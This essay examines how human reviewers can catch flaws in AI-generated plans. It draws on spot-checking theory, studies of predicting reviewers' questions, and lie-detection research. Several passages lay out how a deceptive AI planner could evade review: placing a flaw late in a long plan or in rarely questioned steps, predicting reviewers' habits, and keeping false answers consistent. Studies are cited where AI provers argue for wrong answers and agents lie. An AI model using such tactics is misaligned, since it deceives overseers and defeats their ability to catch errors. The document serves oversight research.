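The figures so far are low because a single flaw can affect just one step out of 100. If instead 10% of the requirements fail, 20 independent random questions will find at least one failure 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues rely on this effect for robust computations, which tolerate some fraction ε of wrong judgments. After the prover has committed to all the judgments, one of their protocols makes 2/ε random checks, or 20 when ε is 10%.

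The planner must also be unable to predict which steps will be sampled. Suppose it has to accept ten flawed steps and knows that the reviewer has the 80% habit. It puts all ten among the unfamiliar steps, and 20 questions then find at least one 40% of the time instead of 88%. If the ten flawed steps are next to each other, a random run of 20 neighbouring steps does even worse and includes one only 29% of the time.

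*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) gives a counterexample, based on a majority claim, that shows how completely checking can fail when the prover knows the sample. Suppose a prover claims that most of 1,000 expert judgments are "yes", and a fixed public rule determines which 20 the verifier will look up. If those 20 are "yes" and the other 980 are "no", the prover can report "yes" 1,000 times and pass every check, although 98% of its report is false. The paper uses this idea to prove that robustness is not enough for a broad class of single-message proofs with a deterministic public verifier. Its own method for robust computations gives the verifier a secret key that hides which positions it will check.

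### Forcing errors to spread

Mathematical proofs can be rewritten so that any error affects many places. This is done with an error-correcting code, which turns each text into a longer one so that the encoded versions of any two different texts differ in many places. Polynomials, which served a similar purpose in the sum-check protocol, provide such a code. For example, 100 numbers can be encoded by using them as the coefficients of a polynomial and writing down its value at every element of a field with 1,009 elements. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 99 points, so changing even one of the 100 numbers changes at least 910 of the 1,009 values. A check of one randomly chosen value then has at least a 90% chance of finding a changed one.

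Probabilistically checkable proofs build on such codes. The prover encodes the whole proof so that any purported proof of a false claim must break the rules in many places. A 1992 theorem established that every proof a computer can check efficiently can be encoded this way. The verifier reads only a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is. It catches a false claim at least half the time, so repetition helps as much as it did with the coin tosses. Here too, the prover must finish writing before it learns the positions.

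Nobody has such an encoding for plans in ordinary language. The codes work because a computer can apply the rules of a formal proof to every line. But whether step 62 is correct depends on how nurses record allergies, so checking it takes someone who knows the hospital. Theorists model this kind of outside knowledge as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied computations that depend on a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. They proved that no general method lets a verifier confirm the results with far fewer oracle questions than the computation itself needs, even if the verifier can question the prover. Earlier work had already ruled out efficient probabilistically checkable proofs in this setting. Because the oracle's answers are unrelated, checking some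 of them can't reveal an error in another. Human judgments aren't random, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better method for reviewing plans, but such a method would have to exploit some structure in the judgments.

Chen and colleagues identify one structure that would be enough: if the oracle behaves like a polynomial of low degree, a verifier can check all of its answers at once with a single random question. That question is a weighted mixture of all the original ones. A database can be extended mathematically to answer it, but a pharmacist can't answer a weighted mixture of questions about typed-in allergies and Saturday staffing. Chen and colleagues also suggest that asking several people, or rephrasing a question, could make some tasks robust. This would guard against mistaken judgments about step 62, but it wouldn't make a flaw in that step show up in any others.

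Goldwasser and Kalai offer another solution for cases where a single wrong answer can change the result. Each outside source digitally signs its answers, so the prover can't misreport them and the verifier doesn't need to sample. In the hospital, qualified staff would have to judge and sign off on every step, which is the work that spot checks were meant to save.

A reviewer can sometimes get a similar spread by sampling something other than steps. Suppose 15% of the hospital's patients have a typed-in allergy, and the hospital tests the plan on a copy of its records. Step 62 damages all of those patients' records. Comparing the old and new records of 20 random patients would reveal the problem 96% of the time, even though the flaw makes up only 1% of the plan. The same comparison would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one patient in 10,000.

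### Fixed plans and foreseen questions

These calculations apply to one review of one fixed plan. Zhang and colleagues treat any revision as the start of a new review, and their guarantee does not limit the total error over several reviews. If each review has a 5% chance of passing a flawed plan, a planner that submits ten flawed versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved, and it also sees what the reviewer asks each time.

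The table below shows what a dishonest planner can do in a single review of the hospital's plan. "Foreseen" means the planner knows the actual questions in advance. If it knows only the reviewer's habits and the plan is fixed, its risk of discovery is the chance that the reviewer examines the step they check least often.

| | Questions not foreseen | Questions foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before questioning | It can only hope that no question falls on the flawed step. If the reviewer draws 20 different steps at random, a single flaw escapes 80% of the time. | It puts the flaw in a step that the reviewer won't ask about, and answers every question truthfully. The flaw always escapes. |
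| Plan not fixed | It repairs each step when the reviewer asks about it. Every answer looks right, even if all the other steps are flawed. | It prepares good answers to the expected questions and neglects the rest of the plan. If a prediction turns out to be wrong, it can still rewrite the step. |

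## Can an AI predict what a human reviewer will ask?

An AI planner that can predict a reviewer's questions can leave a flaw in a step the reviewer won't ask about. No published study appears to have measured how well an AI can predict what people will ask when they review its plans. The nearest evidence comes from courtrooms, peer review, software review, news interviews and everyday chats, where researchers have compared AI models' questions or criticisms with those people actually raised.

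### Questions from Supreme Court justices

Before the US Supreme Court decides a case, lawyers for each side argue it while the nine justices interrupt with questions. Lawyers who can afford it rehearse in moot courts, often in front of former judges. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could play the justices in these rehearsals. They built eight simulators from five models. Five simulators used only a prompt, and the other three could also search the case files and look up each justice's voting record.

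The researchers divided the arguments from 62 cases into 168 sections, each running from a lawyer's opening statement to the end of the questioning. For 30 randomly chosen sections, they gave each simulator the opening statement and had it write three questions as each of the nine justices. GPT-4o listed the legal issues in the real transcript, and gpt-oss-120b judged which of them the 27 simulated questions had covered.

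An issue counted as *touched* if the simulated questions addressed any part of it, and as *fully covered* only if they addressed every part. In one tax case, the issue was whether decisions by an appeals office formally bind the tax authority or are informal acts with no lasting effect. A simulated justice asked why such a decision could not itself be appealed. The question touched the issue, since the possibility of an appeal bears on whether the decision is binding, but didn't fully cover it because it left out the contrast between formal and informal decisions.

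Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues, and the best one fully covered 41%. The best simulator touched on about 90% of the issues in some sections, but only about half in roughly one section in seven.

The simulators had to forecast the whole interrogation without seeing any of the lawyer's answers, and the list of issues included those that came up only in follow-up questions. No experienced lawyer attempted the same task, so it's hard to say whether 60% is impressive. Much of what the justices will ask about is already in the written briefs, and a good law student might do as well. The scores are also open to doubt, because gpt-oss-120b graded its own questions as well as the other simulators', and its prompt-only version came first.

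Other features of the study probably make its results underestimate what a planner could do now. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable. The researchers also didn't train any of them on the justices' past questions, whereas a developer with thousands of recorded plan reviews could easily train a model on its reviewers' questions. But giving the simulators more information didn't help. The three that could search files and voting records ranked fifth, sixth and seventh out of eight for coverage.

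The simulated questions were also less varied than the real ones, and most fell into one or two categories, such as criticism of the lawyer's position or the implications of a ruling. Some of the missing variety wouldn't matter to a planner, because it consisted of jokes and of remarks that the justices aimed at one another. But a planner that expects only typical questions could be unprepared for an unusual one that exposes a flaw.

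### Comments from peer reviewers

Researchers have tested newer models on scientific peer review, in which experts criticise a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two other models review 50 submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The models read the same versions as the human reviewers, and they had no web access, so they couldn't look up the real reviews.

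GPT-5's reviews contained 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised at ICLR and 33% of those at *Nature Communications*. A single human reviewer raised only 27% and 14%, respectively, of the weaknesses that the same paper's other reviewers had raised. Most of GPT-5's advantage came from raising more concerns, typically 36 per review against a human's 11. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. GPT-5 anticipated 46% of the concerns rated essential but only 12% of the minor ones.

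A planner can prepare answers to as many questions as it likes, so a long list of predicted questions doesn't hurt it. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, had a model produce 512 different concerns about each of ten ICLR papers before anyone opened the real reviews. Their program rejected any concern that resembled an earlier one and asked for a replacement. These lists covered 140 of the 178 issues that reviewers had raised, or 79%. When the program allowed repeats, lists of the same length covered only 80 issues. Each list without repeats took about ten million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An author who prepared for all 512 concerns would still have faced about four unforeseen issues per paper.

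Parsa and Rezaei then had models choose 32 concerns from a pool of 256 for a short report to the author. The best 32, chosen with hindsight, would have covered 79% of the reviewers' issues, weighted by seriousness. The models' choices covered only 40–44%. The models were therefore much better at listing possible concerns than at picking the ones reviewers raised, although they were choosing concerns for a useful report and not purely trying to predict the reviews.

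These figures rest on ten papers and on one AI model's judgments of whether two concerns are the same. Parsa and Rezaei's judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 660 matches among 45,568 pairs of concerns and issues. With the same pairs and threshold, DeepSeek V4 Flash found eight. Parsa and Rezaei treat DeepSeek's result as a failure of calibration, but their check by human experts is incomplete, so it is unclear how many of the 660 matches people would accept.

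Results from software review are lower. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared the comments of eight AI models with those of human engineers on 350 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The models found 15–31% of the issues the engineers flagged, and did worse when given more of the surrounding code. However, Kumar was measuring the quality of ordinary reviews, which aren't meant to include the hundreds of unlikely concerns that made Parsa and Rezaei's lists so broad.

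A more basic limitation of most of this work is that the models were looking for problems, not predicting what a particular person would say. An AI reviewer may find real flaws that people don't care about. *PRISM* (2026) reports that, for one paper, four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the humans' points concerned experimental design, while five of the AI's concerned the method's scope and limits. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) likewise reports that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do.

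In reviews of 300 ICLR submissions, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI models complained more often about missing comparisons with other methods, whereas people more often raised computing costs. These differences don't make people unpredictable, because a planner that knew about them could correct for them. An AI that has to predict what a pharmacist will ask about a hospital's plan shouldn't only list the faults it would find itself.

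### The very next question

It is easier to predict the topics of a whole review than the next question. Spangher, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 NPR and CNN interviews for *NewsInterview*. They showed Llama 3.1 the first part of an interview and had it write the journalist's next question. A former journalist tried the same task. GPT-4o then compared each attempt with the question the interviewer had asked. The model's results below are for the version that reasoned step by step before answering.

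| How the guess matched the real question | Llama 3.1 | Former journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Sought the same information | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Had the same motivation | 5.2% | 35.4% |
| Had a similar style | 12.8% | 40.2% |
| Played the same role in the conversation | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| Suited the context similarly well | 56.9% | 60.3% |

According to the table, the model's guesses were identical to the real question more often than they were requests for the same information, which makes no sense because identical questions request the same information. The smallest differences in the table are therefore probably noise. The gap between the model and the journalist is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is weak evidence about models released two years later. The journalist's results are more informative. The journalist, who knew the trade and had read the interview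 so far, sought the same information as the real interviewer only about one time in six.

Prediction seems much more accurate when it concerns only the type of the next message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, sorted users' messages to AI assistants into six types, such as starting a new task, changing the current one or objecting to a mistake. A small model predicted the type of the next message from the conversation so far and a short profile of the user. It agreed with human experts 71% of the time, compared with 88% for a version that could see the message itself. Chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement, judging by the agreement statistics.

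An AI that correctly predicts what type of request a reviewer will make still doesn't know what the request will say. For example, a user planning a holiday might ask to "focus on Southeast Asia instead" or ask for cheaper hotels. Both requests change the current task, so a planner that expected a change of task still wouldn't know which change the user wanted. Likewise, a planner that knew a reviewer was about to object wouldn't know what the objection was.

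None of these percentages can replace *g*, the chance of guessing a coin toss, in the earlier calculations. They measure other things, such as the share of issues that 27 questions touched (60%) or how often the right type was named out of six, so raising them to the power of 20 would give a meaningless number.

### Where people don't look

To hide a flaw, a planner needs to predict which questions a reviewer *won't* ask. Software review offers some direct evidence, because websites such as GitHub record which parts of a change received comments. These sites normally list the changed files in alphabetical order, regardless of how risky each file is.

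File order still affects what reviewers examine. *First Come First Served* (2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests and found that files near the top of the list received more comments than later ones, even after allowing for differences such as the number of added lines. In its experiment, 106 participants looked for two defects in different files. The file's position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first.

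Longer lists also leave more files without comment. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which covers 330,343 pull requests, reports that each additional file reduced the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, adding ten files cuts the odds by 60%. A careful reviewer may still have read a file without comments and found nothing wrong, and Rahman and colleagues found that comments were a poor guide to whether a file was later found to have bugs. Files later in the list were involved in bug fixes only slightly more often than earlier ones, at 61.5% for the thirtieth file against 56.7% for the first.

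A planner usually decides how many steps a plan has and what order they come in. If reviewers of plans behave like reviewers of code, the planner could make a flaw less likely to attract a question by placing it late in a long plan, even without knowing anything about the individual reviewer.

People have trouble avoiding such patterns even when they are trying to be unpredictable. In a 1972 survey of experiments, the psychologist Willem Wagenaar reported that people generally fail when they try to write random sequences. A common mistake is to switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built simple machines that played a guessing game against people and won more than half the rounds by detecting patterns in their opponents' choices.

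In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller ran hide-and-seek experiments in which one player hid a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and another player opened one box. If both chose at random, the seeker would win 25% of the time. *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) pooled the results of several such games. About 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, while about 15% of seekers opened the last one. A hider who knew this could have used the last box and cut the risk of discovery from 25% to about 15%.

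These players had almost no reason to prefer one box to another, but a pharmacist reviewing a hospital's plan has good reasons to ask about medication first, so a planner has more basis for predicting the pharmacist's questions.

### How much foresight would be enough?

A fairly crude forecast could be enough to hide a flaw, even if it doesn't predict any individual question. Suppose a planner can only divide the 100 steps into a half that is likely to attract questions and a half that isn't. Suppose also that 95% of the reviewer's questions fall in the first half and the rest are spread evenly over the second. The chance that at least one of 20 questions is about a particular step in the second half is then only 2%, compared with 18% if the questions were spread evenly over all 100 steps.

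If the forecast is worse and 30% of the questions fall in the half predicted to draw few questions, the chance rises to 11%. Even a mediocre forecast therefore helps a planner, which only has to find a step that reviewers rarely ask about, not the one they examine least.

None of the studies reports how often people raised the topics that a model considered least likely, and high coverage doesn't measure this. Parsa and Rezaei's lists of 512 concerns were very broad, but about one in five of the reviewers' issues fell outside them. A planner that treated everything missing from its list as safe would sometimes have been wrong.

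### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

Expert reviewers also ask questions that depend on earlier answers. A vague answer about backups may lead a network engineer to ask where the old records will be stored, and then about the typed-in allergies. The journalist's poor results suggest that such follow-ups are hard to predict. But the planner can try to steer the conversation through its answers, and it can make a new forecast after every question.

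Reviewers also differ from one another. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) had an AI model extract the problems raised in hundreds of thousands of reviews and match those that were the same. In reviews for ICLR 2026, two reviewers of the same paper shared on average only 12.0% of the problems on the shorter of their two lists. A planner that had studied one reviewer would have learned little about which problems the next one would raise.

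That protection may be weakening. In reviews for ICLR 2027, the overlap was 21.3%. Across the two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI-written or AI-edited text overlapped 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. The overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so detected AI use doesn't account for the whole change. If reviewers of plans let an AI suggest their questions, those questions may also become more alike, and a planner built on the same model could be especially good at guessing them.

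Reviewers who ask different questions can still overlook the same things. For example, a pharmacist and a network engineer might ask entirely different questions and both overlook the step that updates the printers.

Predicting one person is probably harder than predicting a group. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that AI models playing users tend to behave like a generic user. In one of their tests, a model described the user in a real conversation, and another model used the description to recreate that user's behaviour. Although the description was based on the same conversation, the recreation scored 3.4 out of 10 for fidelity at first and 6.1 after ten rounds of feedback.

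A loose standard for counting matches can overstate how well a planner could prepare its answers. Under the standard used in the moot-court study, "How will you transfer the allergy data?" would probably count as predicting a question about the problem with typed-in allergies, yet a planner might have a good answer to the general question and none to the specific one. A planner trying to hide a flaw needs to predict only the topic, since it can then avoid the allergy steps altogether. Match counts also don't measure whether an unforeseen question would expose a dishonest answer.

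In either case, an AI doesn't need to imitate someone's wording well to predict what they will ask. When GPT-5.6 Sol played users in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), its conversations passed the paper's test of naturalness only 10.2% of the time. A planner can still foresee a question about allergies without knowing how the pharmacist will phrase it.

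### The missing experiment

A direct test would use real plans and people who review such plans for a living. Before each review, the AI would estimate the probability that the reviewer would ask about each step, and the researchers would seal this forecast. The reviewer would then ask 20 questions and note which step each one concerned. Recording step numbers would avoid most of the problem of AI judges disagreeing about whether two questions match.

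*Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), a search-engine benchmark, is a partial model for the design. It withholds the last query of each real search session and allows ten predictions of it, and one of its scores penalises predictions that repeat one another. A test on plans should do something similar for reviewers' questions, but its main result should be how often reviewers asked about the steps the AI had ranked last.

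If the questions covered 20 of 100 steps, the step that a worthless forecast ranked last would be questioned in about 20% of reviews. A little over 100 reviews would usually be enough to distinguish that from 10%. The researchers should also test forecasts from a colleague of the reviewer and from a simple rule, such as "late steps get fewer questions". Without these comparisons, a good score might show only that every reviewer asks about medication.

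Some forecasts should use the reviewer's past questions and others only the plan, to show how much a planner gains from knowing the reviewer. The AI should update its forecast after each answer so that the researchers can score follow-up questions separately. In another group of reviews, a lottery should choose which steps the reviewer asks about. The AI's ranking should not predict those choices, and if it does, information about the lottery has leaked.

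A second stage would measure how much protection reviewers lose by being predictable. The researchers would write a realistic flaw for each of 30 steps and insert one of them into the plan for each review. In half of the reviews the AI would choose the flaw, and in the other half the researchers would draw it at random. The loss of protection would be the difference between the two halves in how often reviewers asked about the flawed step. The researchers would have to record separately whether the reviewer noticed the problem, because the AI might pick a flaw that is hard to recognise instead of one that nobody will ask about.

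## Do unexpected questions expose a false account?

A planner that hasn't foreseen a question will still answer it, and the reviewer then has to judge whether the answer is true. Psychologists who study police interviews have worked on a similar problem, because guilty suspects prepare for questions too. One proposal is to ask about details that a liar probably hasn't prepared but an honest person can remember.

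### Lunch in a restaurant

In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together. Some pairs had, and the others were lying. The interviewer questioned the partners separately. Some questions were easy to foresee, such as what they did in the restaurant. Others concerned space and time, such as where the two sat in relation to the front door, or how long they waited for their food after ordering.

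The lying pairs agreed less than the truthful pairs did, but only on the questions about space and time. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers from how well partners agreed on these questions, compared with 50% by guessing.

Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, explain why foreseeable questions work poorly. Liars who expect an interview agree on a simple story, so their statements are often as consistent as those of truthful pairs, who seldom prepare. A terrorist training manual that police found in Manchester in 2000 told members to practise their answers to likely questions. Liars have not prepared for an unexpected question, such as one about the front door, so each has to guess what the other will say.

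### Statistics and human judges

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled studies of techniques meant to make lying mentally harder, one of which is asking unexpected questions. Across these studies, the techniques led to a correct verdict 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, describe a reply by Levine and colleagues, who objected that the 71% mixed two kinds of result. In some studies people judged who was lying, while in others researchers coded the transcripts and a statistical procedure classified them. When Levine and colleagues separated the two, the statistical procedures were right 78% of the time and the human judges 62%. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital, where a person has to judge the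 answers and nobody has coded transcripts from planners known to have lied.

### Boxes on a campus

Most of this research analysed interviews afterwards, so Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether interviewers could use the technique on the spot. They recruited 120 students, half of whom walked across a university campus to collect some box files from a remote building. The other half only read the instructions for this errand, looked at a map and spent five minutes preparing to pretend they had done it. Ten doctoral students then interviewed 12 people each, without knowing who was lying.

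Every interview had ten questions, and the first five were general. The last five were general for some interviewees, but for others they concerned the planning of the errand, or details of space and time, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door. Afterwards, 111 other people read transcripts of the last five answers and made their own judgements.

| Last five questions | Interviewers: all verdicts correct | Interviewers: liars caught | Readers: all verdicts correct | Readers: liars caught |
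|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 48% | 20% | 52% | 43% |
| Planning | 50% | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| Space and time | 65% | 55% | 68% | 70% |

Overall, the interviewers were right 54% of the time, no better than chance. They believed most people, so they recognised 70% of the truth-tellers but only 38% of the liars. Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that the benefits of unexpected questions seem limited to judgements made after the interview.

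On questions about space and time, however, the interviewers did almost as well as the readers. Their 65% comes from only 40 interviews and could be luck. The readers made 222 judgements, though of only 20 transcripts. The difference between interviewers and readers may be due more to sample size than to the pressure of a live interview. The type of question seems to matter more, since questions about planning helped readers only a little and interviewers hardly at all.

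### A plan that nobody has carried out

Like plan review, the closest experiment in this literature concerns future actions. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, gave each participant a USB stick and ten minutes to plan. Some had to plan to install a presentation program on a university computer. The others had to plan to install a virus and prepare a cover story about the presentation program. A confederate posing as a service desk employee stopped each participant just before they plugged in the stick and took them away for questioning.

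The interviewer asked participants five questions about what they intended to do and five about how they had planned it, such as which part of the presentation was hardest to plan. Of the 77 participants whose interviews were recorded successfully, 38 were lying. When participants later marked each question as expected or unexpected, they marked an average of 2.83 of the five planning questions as unexpected, compared with 1.19 of the five questions about intentions. The planning questions were designed to surprise participants, but more than 40% of the time they did not.

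Raters who didn't know who was lying found no significant difference between liars and truth-tellers in how detailed or plausible their answers were. On the planning questions, the liars' answers contained slightly more details on average (7.1 against 5.2) and seemed slightly more plausible (3.9 against 3.6 out of 5). A word-counting program found one significant difference, that liars used more words about time. In Bogaard and colleagues' overview of earlier experiments on intentions, liars sometimes gave less detail than truth-tellers, sometimes more, and often about the same amount.

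A likely reason is that an honest person has no memory of an event that hasn't happened. Someone who really ate in a restaurant knows where the door was, but someone who really intends to make a presentation may not have decided which part to emphasise, and has to make up an answer just as a liar does. An honest planner has the same problem when a reviewer asks how long step 62 will take. But many questions about a plan concern things that already exist. For example, the old records system contains a definite number of typed-in allergies, and the text of step 62 either mentions them or doesn't.

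### Strain and contradiction

Researchers usually explain the technique in terms of mental strain. A liar has to invent a story, hold back the truth and watch how the interviewer reacts. An unexpected question adds to this strain, so the liar's answer should become shorter, vaguer or less plausible. A truthful person only has to remember, so the question shouldn't affect their answer much.

Parkhouse and Ormerod's results count against this explanation even for people. Liars rated the interview as more demanding than truth-tellers did (4.5 against 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7), but unexpected questions made it harder for both groups by about the same amount. A reviewer who treated signs of effort as signs of lying would also suspect honest people who had to think hard about their answers.

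The method in the restaurant study can work even if the liars are under no strain. Two relaxed liars who had never discussed where they sat would still often give different answers. The question exposes them because each liar's answer has to match what the other says, which they can't change. Answers can also be checked against a person's own earlier statements, a written plan or a hospital's records, which are fixed in the same way.

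Contradiction is a much better sign of a false account than strain is when the planner is an AI. A language model can write a detailed, confident answer to almost any question within seconds. Some models reason for longer on hard questions, but they do so even when they are honest. Strain also depends on lying, so it wouldn't expose a planner that sincerely defends a flawed step. That planner's answers would still conflict with the old system's records.

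But even contradiction is a weaker test for a model than for a pair of suspects. The lunch partners couldn't hear each other's answers, while a model can reread the conversation before every reply and fit its new answer to the old ones. A reviewer can therefore learn more by comparing the model's answers with something outside the conversation.

### A model that defends wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests in which one AI model tried to convince another of a false claim. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answer to each question and an instruction to argue for a wrong one. The verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that wasn't shown the instruction and could question the prover for up to 12 rounds.

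Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. In the other test, Zhang and colleagues also told the prover that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed the prover to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.307), although 198 runs are too few to rule out a real effect of this size.

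These rates are low partly because the verifier, Haiku, was strict. In runs on the same questions with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct initial answers unchanged, and 7 of the 47 wrong ones. A hospital that reviewed plans this strictly would reject or rework a third of the sound ones.

Haiku's knowledge of science probably also helped. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check such difficult claims. A reviewer who doesn't know how allergy records work could have the same problem at step 62, however good the questions are.

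The tests also don't compare expected questions with unexpected ones. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes the protocol they used. The prover breaks its argument into three to five smaller claims, and the verifier challenges the one that looks most suspicious. A prover could often guess which one that would be. No people took part. The prover also followed a short instruction instead of training against the verifier, so a more practised deceiver might do better.

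A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is also easier to attack than a plan with one bad step, because the prover had to argue for something false throughout, whereas a planner would need to lie only if asked about the bad step.

### People questioning AI agents

People had much more trouble than Haiku in a game that Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues ran at an Italian science festival (*RogueAI*, 2026). Each player questioned two AI agents, both running on GPT-4.1, about an invented incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One agent had to tell the truth, and the other was free to lie at any point. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

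Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. Asking more questions didn't help, as players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. In about two-thirds of the games, players put similar questions to both agents, much as Vrij and colleagues' interviewer did with the lunch partners, but this made no significant difference. Players who accused an agent outright were right less often than the others (51% against 60%).

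Players in the game had little to check the agents' answers against. The two agents were rival suspects with separate alibis, so their stories didn't have to match, and the incident was fictional, so there were no independent records to consult. Players had to judge mostly by how convincing the answers sounded.

The lying agent did write differently from the truthful one. It answered with a question three times as often, and it hedged in 30% of its answers compared with 17%. A simple statistical model that used such features picked out the liar 75.6% of the time. These habits are a little like the signs of strain that psychologists look for, but the players rarely seemed to notice them. Relying on them in plan review would also be risky, because a developer could easily train a model to write differently, and other models may not have the same habits.

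In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked a model whether it had lied in its last message and required a yes or no. They ignored the answer and examined the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, at the moment it answered. Across the models they tested, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared) was 0.82. The method doesn't depend on surprise, because the question is always the same, but it requires access to the model's internals. It is also designed to detect lies, so it offers no obvious protection against a planner that is sincerely wrong.

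### Fifty questions for an invented person

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can keep an invented story consistent. The researchers questioned personas, AI models set up to play a particular person, often as stand-ins for human research participants. They took their method from a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who asked suspects linked follow-up questions, confronted them with outside facts and made them repeat their stories.

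Kim and colleagues interviewed eight groups of ten personas and 63 real people. Each interview began with ten standard questions on topics such as age, work and family. A separate AI model then asked 40 follow-up questions based on the interviewee's earlier answers and searched the web for the places and organisations the interviewee mentioned. It ended by repeating the first ten questions.

Some contradictions appeared only after several answers. One persona named its spouse, later mentioned that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. The contradiction depends on all three statements, so a reviewer who compared each new answer only with the previous one would have missed it.

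Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the real people did, partly because they avoided answering. On average, personas in those five groups gave evasive or irrelevant replies to between 29% and 80% of the questions, compared with 14% for the real people. Personas from Character.ai, a commercial chatbot service, were more forthcoming and gave checkable facts more often than the real people, but web searches refuted about 21% of their claims, compared with 5% of the real people's. A reviewer who counts only contradictions therefore rewards vagueness, so it would be safer to treat an evasive answer as a failed check.

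Real people contradicted themselves too, in about 6% of their answers, or roughly three times in a 50-question interview. An AI model did the scoring, so some of these contradictions may be scoring errors. A hospital that rejected a plan at the first inconsistency could therefore reject many good plans. An inconsistency is a better reason to check the step in question than to reject the whole plan.

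The personas had no secret to protect, so the experiment doesn't show how well a deceptive model would keep up a false account under unexpected questions. Several groups also ran on specially trained or older systems, and a current model with the whole conversation in its context would probably make fewer such slips.

### An account that doesn't exist yet

A guilty suspect knows what happened and has to keep it out of the story. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives reason to doubt that a language model always has such a hidden truth in mind. In one of its tests, a number-guessing game, a model says it has picked a number from 1 to 10. A player then asks about a different number in each of ten separate copies of the conversation. If the model has a number in mind, its probabilities of answering "yes" across the ten copies must add up to exactly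 1.

The paper's hypothesis is that models produce whatever reply best fits the conversation so far and have no stable hidden choice. In its yes-or-no game, models eventually contradicted themselves as the constraints from earlier answers accumulated. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) uses a similar game to score models on consistency. The model picks a secret word from a fixed list and loses as soon as its answers rule out every word or it confirms a word it has already ruled out.

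*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to look for deliberate lies. When the player is about to identify the object, the researchers copy the conversation and question the copies separately. If only a cat and a dog are still possible, and one copy denies the cat while another denies the dog, the denials can't both be true. Like the lunch partners, neither copy knows what the other has said. But the conflict doesn't prove an intention to deceive, because a model that never settled on an animal could also give contradictory denials.

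A planner may likewise have no settled view of what step 62 does with typed-in allergies until someone asks. An unexpected question then leads the planner to write a new account, not reveal a hidden one, and the planner can keep its later answers consistent with what it wrote.

Reviewers therefore gain most from questions whose answers they can check against something the planner doesn't control. If a pharmacist asks whether step 62 is safe, the planner can reply with a fluent paragraph that gives her nothing to check. If she asks how many patients have a typed-in allergy and which instruction copies those entries, she can count the entries in the old system and look for the instruction in the copy of the plan filed on Thursday.

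## How can a reviewer ask questions that cannot be anticipated?

The pharmacist's question about typed-in allergies exposes the flaw only if she thinks to ask it, and a planner that has learned her habits may predict that she won't. She can keep it from predicting her questions by rolling dice to choose what she asks about. Pennsylvania officials did something similar to start the audit of one general election, rolling 20 ten-sided dice to produce a "seed number", according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice*. A computer program used the seed to select random batches of ballots, which county auditors counted by hand.

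### A review by dice

The hospital could adapt the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe for the conference schedule:

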